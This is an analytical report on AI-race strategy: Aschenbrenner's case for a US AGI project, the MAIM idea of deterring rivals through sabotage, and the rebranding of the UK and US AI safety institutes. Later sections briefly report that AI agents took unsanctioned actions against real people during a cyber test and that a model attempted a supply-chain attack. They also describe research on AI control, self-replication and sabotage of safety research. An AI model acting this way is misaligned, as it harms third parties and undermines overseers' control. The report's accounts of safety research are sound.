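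In *The Project*, the essay's chapter on the role of government, he writes that he almost never favours heavy state involvement in technology, and that he thought the same about AGI until he joined an AI lab. He came to see the labs as startups with dreadful security, few internal controls and the usual commercial incentives. Other people who have worked at the labs can check this description, which is some evidence that his change of mind was reasoned. His experience explains why he wants the government to take charge of AGI, but it does little to explain why he sees China as the main danger.

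Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. The fund is listed on Aalborg's undated page at more than $1.5 billion. It gives him a financial interest in persuading investors that AI will advance quickly, and he would probably also gain if Congress spent trillions on chips and power, as he predicts. However, he writes that he had been discussing a government project with friends in San Francisco for the past year, so he seems to have had the idea well before he lost his job and started the fund.

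### The case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner starts by extending trends in AI progress to conclude that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He measures this progress in orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Ten times as much computing power and algorithms ten times as efficient together add two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. He also counts gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by giving a chatbot tools.

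AGI would then speed up AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold gain, into less than a year. This implies that human researchers achieve roughly a threefold gain each year. He expects the faster research to produce superintelligence. He considers several bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but thinks none of them is certain to slow the process down.

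Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that this forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. It was also bolder than the consensus. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose estimates gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that the estimated dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and that AI coding agents may already be the early stages of a feedback loop. Aschenbrenner's dates look more plausible in 2026 than in 2024, though coding agents that help engineers work faster are still far from producing a decade of progress in a year.

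In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner makes the military part of his argument by comparing a future war to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army after 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this difference to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence can compress a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's. He thinks such a lead would even allow a country to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, by finding submarines using better sensors and sabotaging missiles with tiny drones.

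In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that China could compete "if and when" the Communist Party understood what AGI meant, by building more than the US and stealing its algorithms. He did not claim that China was already racing. Chinese factories could make only older and less efficient chips, but he thought China could afford the extra expense. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for at most 60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is then at most 12% of the total, so tripling that cost would make the data centre at most 24% more expensive.

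This calculation assumes China can make enough chips, which Aschenbrenner called a critical open question. If Chhabra was right in 2025 to estimate that American-designed chips had a roughly hundredfold lead in output, Aschenbrenner had underestimated how much volume mattered.

"Situational Awareness" argues that a large lead gives a country time to pause for safety. Suppose the leading country discovers halfway through the intelligence explosion that it can no longer tell whether its AI is trustworthy, and it needs six months to find out. If it is two months ahead, pausing will put its rival four months in front, but if it is two years ahead, it can pause and still lead by 18 months. Aschenbrenner calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. He thinks a country in a close race would never dare to pause.

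He rejects a treaty for a related reason. The US and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a little cheating would not have changed much. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead by secretly breaking a treaty.

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take control of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He thinks it could do so without nationalising the leading labs, which might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon as Boeing does, while a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He argues that only a government can keep Chinese spies out, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. In his plan, Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries would join a coalition with the US. Once the US was clearly going to win, it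 would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on dangerous uses of AI.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction and that he does not know whether the government project would be competent. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the EA Forum, objects that his essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century efforts to remove existential threats failed because governments put national security ahead of the security of humanity. Even if Aschenbrenner is right that governments will panic, that does not show that anyone should encourage them to. His own text partly supports the objection, since he also writes that the United States "must win" and that an earlier government project would be better.

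Another forum post, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, disputes the prediction itself. The author asks which difficult step in building AGI the US could stop China from reproducing. The author doubts that the software that lets a model work through long tasks is such a step, because a few engineers at the author's startup built a good version in a few months.

### The commission's proposal

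According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a crash AI programme, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent its annual report to Congress. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The essay may have influenced the commission, but the timing does not prove it.

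The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* in his newsletter Obsolete. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the US race to build it. He argued that China's stated wish to lead the world in AI was a different aim from building AGI.

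Lovely also found technical mistakes. The report mentions "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a model. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans and then, in the same sentence, as AI that surpasses the best human minds at every task. These mistakes make the commission look careless, but they have no bearing on what China intends. Lovely compares the commission's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the US. New intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the US had dozens.

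The commission was asking Congress for a wartime effort, so it needed to give some evidence that China was racing. Officials may have evidence they cannot publish, and Lovely did not claim to know that China was not racing.

The writer Gwern replied to Lovely on LessWrong and took his argument further. He relayed the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had met investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project, and the people he met were quietly confident that China could copy any American breakthrough within a few years and then produce it more cheaply. Gwern then asked what the US would do if it won. It might have AGI a year before China, and its success would frighten China into a crash programme of its own. The US could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell China the technology or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth. He argued that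 the year's lead would achieve nothing lasting if the US was unwilling to do anything that would stop China.

Aschenbrenner's plan for that year is a deal with China, which he expects American dominance to persuade it to accept. He cites the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that this method works. But those agreements came after the Soviet Union and China had tested their own bombs. The US considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Gwern was asking about the main rival, and American leadership did not stop the main rivals from getting the bomb, though it may have stopped many smaller countries.

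### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) listed the commission's proposal among the strategies it opposed. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data services to AI developers and the Pentagon. Schmidt and Wang therefore had closer ties to the security establishment than Aschenbrenner did, and the paper was more cautious than his about seeking dominance.

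In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues describe a government that learns its rival is close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so they argue it will try to disable the project first. The rival knows this, which gives it a reason not to start. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

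"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe attacks that a government could make on a rival's AI projects. It could begin by spying on developers, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. It could also openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If these methods failed, it could bomb the building or threaten targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, defending against all this would be nearly impossible. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still sabotage it.

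"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that a US Manhattan Project for AI would be an obvious target, because satellites could find the compound and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. It also argues that China would not wait quietly for the US to gain control over China or lose control of the AI. The paper expects the typical result of such a project to be extreme escalation, and the worst foreseeable result to be human extinction.

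"Superintelligence Strategy" pairs deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. It proposes that governments track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. A chip's location could be checked by timing signals between it and known landmarks. Signals travel at most about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than two milliseconds, the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. The paper also proposes mandatory government tests of whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping someone make weapons. However, its example of smuggling is a shipment of chips from Singapore to China, so a policy it presents as protection against terrorists would also restrict China.

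On competitiveness, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends making advanced chips in the US, adopting AI-enabled weapons, securing supplies of drones and making immigration easier for AI scientists. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the paper warns that a Chinese invasion could turn the West's advantage in chips into a Chinese one. It argues that the West should remain at the forefront of AI. It accepts a race for economic and military strength but rejects trying to use superintelligence to win that race permanently.

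### What changed from Hendrycks's earlier work

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same year Hendrycks and colleagues listed an AI race among the main possible causes of an AI catastrophe. Their later paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, still warns that competition will push companies and armies to hand decisions to machines, and it calls loss of control highly likely if anyone attempts a full-speed intelligence explosion.

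The main change in "Superintelligence Strategy" is that it presents rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as three threats to national security, and takes its remedies from Cold War strategy. It dismisses a voluntary pause because armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the pause, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. This could be a reasoned change, since the paper gives an argument that readers can assess. It could also be tactical wording, chosen because officials understand deterrence better than they understand AI alignment. The text fits both explanations, but it shows that a safety researcher can adopt the language of national security and still oppose a race to superintelligence.

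Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks start from almost the same forecast. Hendrycks and his colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and calculate that even a tenfold increase in overall speed would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree mainly about what people could do with such a system.

| Question | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues |
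|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to control superintelligence? | Unsolved but solvable, given time | Needs constant management, with no final solution |
| Should the US seek dominance? | Yes, and then offer rivals a deal | No, because rivals would sabotage the attempt |
| How secure should AI labs be? | Able to keep out Chinese intelligence | Able to keep out terrorists, since keeping out a superpower is implausible |
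| What would restrain China? | A large American lead | The threat of sabotage, supported by inspections |
| When should superintelligence arrive? | By 2030, through an American-led project | Later and slowly, under international supervision |

The papers' most important disagreement is about control. If alignment is a technical problem that researchers can solve in six months or two years, a country with a large enough lead has time to solve it. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is more like steering a large institution, where every correction creates new problems and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. In that case, an extra year would help, but the leading country still would not know when it was safe to continue.

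Hendrycks and colleagues would also accept much less risk. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They want governments to stay near that figure, but fear that a race would lead governments to accept a risk above 10%, more than 30,000 times as high.

### The security dilemma

In what international relations scholars call a "security dilemma", one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm too. Everyone may end up in more danger, even if nobody wanted to attack. Rendall and colleagues think the prospect of superintelligence could create an intense security dilemma. Governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI. Each side may overestimate its chances in a war, or fear that the other is about to pull ahead.

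A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect this fear can have. Suppose a government values winning the race at 130, a lasting stand-off at 100, domination by its rival at 20 and losing control of AI at 0. If it races, it loses control with probability *p* and otherwise wins, so racing is worth 130(1 − *p*). If it believes its rival is holding back, it expects a stand-off worth 100 if it doesn't race, so it races only if the risk of losing control is below about 23%. If it believes its rival will win unless it races, not racing is worth only 20, so it races at any risk below about 85%. Unsupported claims about China's intentions can do so much harm because they can lead a government to accept a much higher risk from equally dangerous technology.

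Aschenbrenner knows that a race could start a war. He writes that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", because countries that are behind would have little time to disable the leader's data centres. He hopes a large lead and a generous offer would prevent this, but a larger lead gives China a stronger reason to attack while it still can. China would also have to trust a country that would soon be strong enough to break its promises. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments, but China would have to decide whether to attack before it could rely on that.

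Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war with another over a computing project that looks harmless. If this is right, Aschenbrenner's plan is less likely to start a war than his critics fear, but MAIM is also weaker, because it requires China to be willing to attack. These doubts would not apply if everyone could see an intelligence explosion happening, since a government facing permanent domination might risk nuclear war, as the US did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

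### Could either side win outright?

The Gulf War is an imperfect guide to whether superintelligence would bring military dominance. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent years building its equipment and training people to use it. A country two years ahead in superintelligence might have designs for extraordinary weapons but not yet have built any. Hendrycks and colleagues, who also take the danger of dominance seriously, point out that how fast a country could build a missile defence might still depend on its existing factories.

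Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would solve robotics, and that robot factories would then multiply until the leading country could outproduce everyone. He concedes that nobody knows how much practical obstacles would slow this down. He also says that building things quickly is what China does best, so a US lead in algorithms might have to overcome a Chinese lead in construction and manufacturing before it produced the weapons he describes. He suggests that early superintelligence might be able to disable China's armed forces with a cyberattack, which would avoid this difficulty. For his argument to hold, the attack would also have to work against China's nuclear forces and leave China unable to retaliate.

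If dominance is impossible, the US gains much less from winning, but a race could still be dangerous. China might strike if it wrongly believed the US was about to become invincible.

### Is deterrence stable?

The trigger for a response is harder to recognize under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence, because a training run that might lead to superintelligence can look much like one that will produce a better chatbot. Governments would have to agree on which projects were intolerable and detect them in time. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits, though they admit that such systems are speculative. Inspections would also have to overcome much of the mistrust that led the researchers to reject a moratorium, but they argue that the threat of sabotage would give governments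 a reason to let inspectors in.

The secrecy of the milder attacks creates another problem. Training runs often fail on their own, which helps to hide sabotage. But a government that does not know it has been attacked will not be deterred from repeating the run, and one that suspects an attack may retaliate for an ordinary software fault. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that each side should publicize its readiness to sabotage while keeping particular operations quiet. That would preserve the general threat, but it would also encourage governments to suspect sabotage when a run fails for ordinary reasons.

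Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They also say that powerful companies were already running several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence, but they do not report that a rival had disabled any of them. Governments may not yet have seen these projects as threats, or the sabotage may have been secret. Either way, the claim that deterrence already works is hard to test.

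Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider MAIM as an alternative to racing, worry that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a government would have to threaten missile strikes, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to agree not to fortify their data centres, and advise against trying to secure AI labs against a superpower. But companies have commercial reasons to keep Chinese competitors out, and Aschenbrenner wants the US government to help them do it. If they succeed, China will have fewer ways to stop an American project without bombing it.

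## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

In September 2023, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a small team inside the technology department, announced that Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety would help it prepare for an international summit on AI safety. Eighteen months later, Hendrycks proposed deterring AI projects by sabotage. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and on 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Both names are abbreviated as AISI. The institute's American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name later in 2025.

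Kyle, the minister whose department included the British institute, imposed the new name, whatever the institute's researchers thought of it. He told the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and military leaders, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute".

### What Kyle added and dropped

Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, announced three additions to the institute's work:

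- a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as making images of child sexual abuse with AI;
- a collaboration with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on "dual-use" scientific abilities, which can serve both ordinary research and the making of weapons;
- a leading role in testing AI models from any country, whether or not their developers let people download them.

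The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that his department would handle bias through other programmes, including a competition to find ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the Munich speech, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". He gave the same explanation in a report by Brooksl, saying he wanted to be honest with the public about what the institute actually did. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

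The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), does not quite support him. The paper, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kyle later ran, set out four areas for testing: misuse by criminals and other attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and DSIT also suggested that the institute might develop ways to find bias in training data.

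In practice the institute had not concentrated on bias. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes tests of publicly available models in April 2024 that covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias. Kyle was removing a duty that the institute formally had but did not treat as central, so his account describes its work more accurately than its remit.

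The institute continued its other research on society after the renaming. It published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people, and investigated whether chatbots misinform voters.

In 2023 DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems from people who might attack them or steal information about them. Its definition of AI safety was much wider, covering deliberate and accidental harms to anyone from individuals to the whole world. Under those definitions, an AI security institute would have been a specialised cybersecurity team. Kyle instead used "security" to mean national security and public protection, which let him keep most of the old remit under the new name.

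On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. The Sovereign AI unit, a separate government body, had negotiated the agreement and would work with Anthropic to find uses for AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would also keep working with the institute on evaluations. Kyle saw no conflict between courting AI companies and examining their products. He argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it, so security would help the economy grow. Economic growth is in the title of the press release and is at least as prominent in these documents as any foreign threat.

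### A national-security framing without a named rival

The four texts from February 2025 differ in what they include, but all use the national-security framing. In Munich, for example, Kyle described AI risks as threats to the British people and their way of life, and to the country's sovereignty and stability.

| Subject | Munich speech | Press release | Letter to Onwurah | Statement to Parliament |
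|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No work on bias or free speech | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger from AI systems themselves | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing models from any country | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping democratic leadership in AI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No | No |

Kyle came closest to the race framing at the end of his speech, when he said that success depended on "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI", a line he repeated to Parliament. The line implies that democracies have a lead and should keep it. But he did not name a rival, say that the US in particular must stay ahead, or call for faster development or for measures to hold another country back. Although his audience could easily have guessed which undemocratic country he had in mind, the texts contain at most a hint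 of the race framing.

He mentioned a Chinese company only once, citing DeepSeek's model as an example of how suddenly innovation can happen. He praised American companies for taking security seriously, then said that the institute should scrutinise every model, wherever it came from. It would share the results with Britain's allies but not with the public.

Kyle also kept the older safety concern about loss of control, which researchers had worried about for years. He told the conference that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI especially, would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

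The language of Cold War competition predated the renaming. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary in 2023, opened the institute's founding paper by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had shocked the US into a space race. In Donelan's comparison, no country was ahead, because the surprise came from humanity's own work.

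The institute's mission statement has since lost this universal tone. The AI Safety Institute's *About us* said the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. AISI's *AI Security Institute* now describes it as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. Scholars of securitisation ask what is to be protected, which was humanity in the first statement and is left for governments to decide in the second. The change is small, and officials rewrite mission statements for many reasons.

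People who do see a race could cite some of the institute's later work as evidence. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading US models in cyber capability. The institute also found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

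AISI presented the second result as a comparison between open models, which anyone can download and modify, and closed ones. This comparison would help a tester worried about criminals judge how soon dangerous abilities become freely available, whichever country the model comes from. An American official worried about China could also use the figures to argue that the US lead is shrinking.

Ministers have since tried to place Britain outside the contest. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, spoke of working with France, Germany and Canada to shape a technology that the US and China dominate. She said this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the US.

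### Work on loss of control

The institute's work on loss of control grew after the name change, even though the press release had not mentioned that risk. An article in Computing, *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, had reported that the institute would turn away from bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. The institute did start to publish research on fraud and child sexual abuse images, as Kyle had said it would.

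In August 2024, before the renaming, AISI announced research on "safety cases" for AI systems more capable than any that then existed, focusing on loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In March 2025, less than a month after the Munich speech, the institute set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control.

The institute later built a test of whether AI systems could copy themselves without human help. It also developed methods of AI control, which aim to stop a system from doing harm even if it is working against its operators. In October 2025 it released ControlArena, a software library for running control experiments. The next month it published the results of alignment tests, which checked whether three of Anthropic's models would act against their users' intentions. By 2026 its researchers were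 testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

The institute also funds research elsewhere. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants to 60 projects, and AISI said the programme's total funding was £27 million after new partners joined.

Only one of the 25 posts on AISI's blog before the renaming was mainly about AI systems escaping human control, judging by their titles and summaries. About 18 of the 72 posts between the renaming and 26 October 2026 were on that subject, counting tests for cheating and for breaking out of a secure environment. Blog posts reflect publicity as well as research, and a young organisation has less to publish, but the increase is too large to be consistent with the claim that the institute abandoned the subject.

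In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. This was a small case of loss of control, and part of the reason the institute now had to study the problem. In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

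### Staff and money

The department employed one AI researcher when the taskforce's chair arrived in June 2023. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. AISI has since claimed over 100 technical staff, while The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counted roughly 100 employees of all kinds. By either figure, the institute had about tripled in size in two years. Some of that growth probably came before the renaming, since the institute had planned to reach 50 to 60 researchers by the end of 2024.

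DSIT (2025) planned to cut the institute's budget by 9%, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27, and then hold it there for three more years, enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT gave only a total for each year, so the plans do not show how much the institute spends on alignment.

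These figures are evidence against a simple version of the accusation that the institute adopted security language to win money. The new name may have protected it from deeper cuts, but it brought no visible increase in funding. The plans could also change. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that the government decided in July to abolish DSIT and move responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

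### From safety research into the institute

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, publicly urged a slowdown of the AI race in April 2023. Two months later he became chair of the taskforce, and he was still chair of the institute in May 2026. He had invested early in Anthropic, but DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold his shares in it and three other AI companies at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from later rises. Hogarth called his choice "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 the New York Times was reporting that it might soon be worth $900 billion.

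Few people in this history gave up as much money as Hogarth did to take a government job. He did so to work on the dangers of advanced AI, twenty months before Kyle changed the institute's name. His sacrifice is good evidence that he took the dangers seriously, but it does little to explain why he later endorsed the word "security".

In Kyle's press release, Hogarth said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The taskforce's early record partly supports this. Three of the first seven members of its advisory board were national-security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Hogarth's first progress report gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as its main examples of risk. He also praised the taskforce's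 director for his "General Groves energy", a reference to the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

Hogarth's vocabulary had nevertheless changed. In May 2024 he was proud to have built one of the world's largest "safety evaluation teams". The new wording may be tactical or simply polite, since a chair quoted in a minister's press release is unlikely to contradict the minister. If contact with intelligence officials changed his views, it could have done so at any time since 2023.

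In his May 2024 report, Hogarth listed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries including the US and China had signed, among the institute's achievements. He wrote that no country could meet the challenge alone. Two years later, he spoke to the New York Times about getting the technology right and the role of government, and did not mention China. In these statements, he neither says that the West must win a race nor repeats his call to slow it.

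Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before joining the British government in October 2023. She became the institute's chief technology officer in 2024 and the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She told the New York Times that she worries most about how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that must respond. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, she described the job as cutting through speculation "with rigorous science". She did not mention China or an American lead in either statement.

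Hogarth and Leung were both in place before the renaming, so they cannot have been chosen for the new security mission. That mission better explains the appointment of Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer wrote in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security.

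Beaumont, an intelligence official, replaced Oliver Ilott, who was a career civil servant rather than a safety researcher and had worked on Covid strategy and Brexit. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, stayed on as chief scientist and research director. In his first annual review, *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), Beaumont welcomed the institute's "clearer, more focused remit" and its exercises with national-security partners. He also reported that it had expanded its alignment tests.

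### The AI Now Institute's objection

Heidy Khlaaf made the most pointed criticism of the renaming. In 2023 she had led the partnership between the taskforce that preceded the institute and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. By 2025 she was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry.

Khlaaf (2025) thought the collaboration with the defence laboratory showed that the government was turning its attention to using advanced AI in defence. She warned that such models have security flaws and that an enemy might extract the sensitive data used to train them. She feared that the institute would examine these systems superficially and then appear to approve them. She wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from industry partnerships.

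She and a colleague developed the argument in a paper about American policy, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). They blame both AI companies and AI safety organisations for using an alleged arms race with China, along with speculative existential risks, to justify weaker standards. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later proposed limits on the risk from nuclear power. His upper limit was about 100 deaths a year per million people, and his design target was a thousandth of that or less. Starr thought that engineers should measure risks and that society should decide which ones to accept. On this view, the safety researchers had already claimed a decision that belonged to the public, so they were never a neutral group that the security establishment captured.

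Kyle's letter to Onwurah, sent ten days after Khlaaf's statement, covers some of the same ground. He wrote that the institute and the defence laboratory were assessing what advanced AI could do in science, and did not mention using it in weapons or military planning. The founding paper had also ruled out certifying any system as "safe" or taking responsibility for its release. These points weaken the charge that the institute would approve military AI, although a government could still cite a reassuring test result to justify buying a system.

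Khlaaf wanted evaluators to be independent of industry, but Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with AI companies. The government has a practical reason for this position, because the institute has no power to demand access to a model before release. But relying on companies for access gives them influence over what the institute can examine. According to the New York Times, companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their leading models, and the institute keeps much of its own research private.

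### Dependence on American models

Britain has no leading AI developer, so the institute also depends on the American government's goodwill. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. By September that access looked less secure. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the US had access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

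On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the US government and the companies. He admitted that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not assume any arrangement was permanent (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute therefore has a strong reason to avoid offending Washington, whatever its staff think about a race with China.

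## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said it would assess "adversary AI systems" and help the US dominate international standards. His language was less restrained than that of Peter Kyle, who had avoided naming a rival country when he renamed the British institute. Lutnick was acting under President Trump's direction, so this change was also imposed. But the Biden administration had already tied the institute to national security and American leadership, and Lutnick kept more of that work than his rhetoric suggested.

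### The security mission under Biden

President Biden's Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, to coincide with an AI safety summit in Britain that Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, attended. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards for companies. In the department's founding announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), Raimondo linked the institute to technological progress "for the common good". The department planned standards for testing AI models, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study emerging risks. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, also lists work on algorithmic discrimination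 and privacy.

Raimondo made Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 Kelly still described the institute's job as reducing the risks of AI models, with an emphasis on watermarks to help people tell synthetic content from real.

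The White House gave the institute a more specific job in a National Security Memorandum on AI, released on 24 October 2024. Biden had ordered the memorandum a year earlier, two days before the Commerce Department announced the institute, so he had planned a security policy for AI from the beginning. The memorandum's title, as given in CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* (2024), begins with advancing American leadership in AI and ends with safety, security and trustworthiness.

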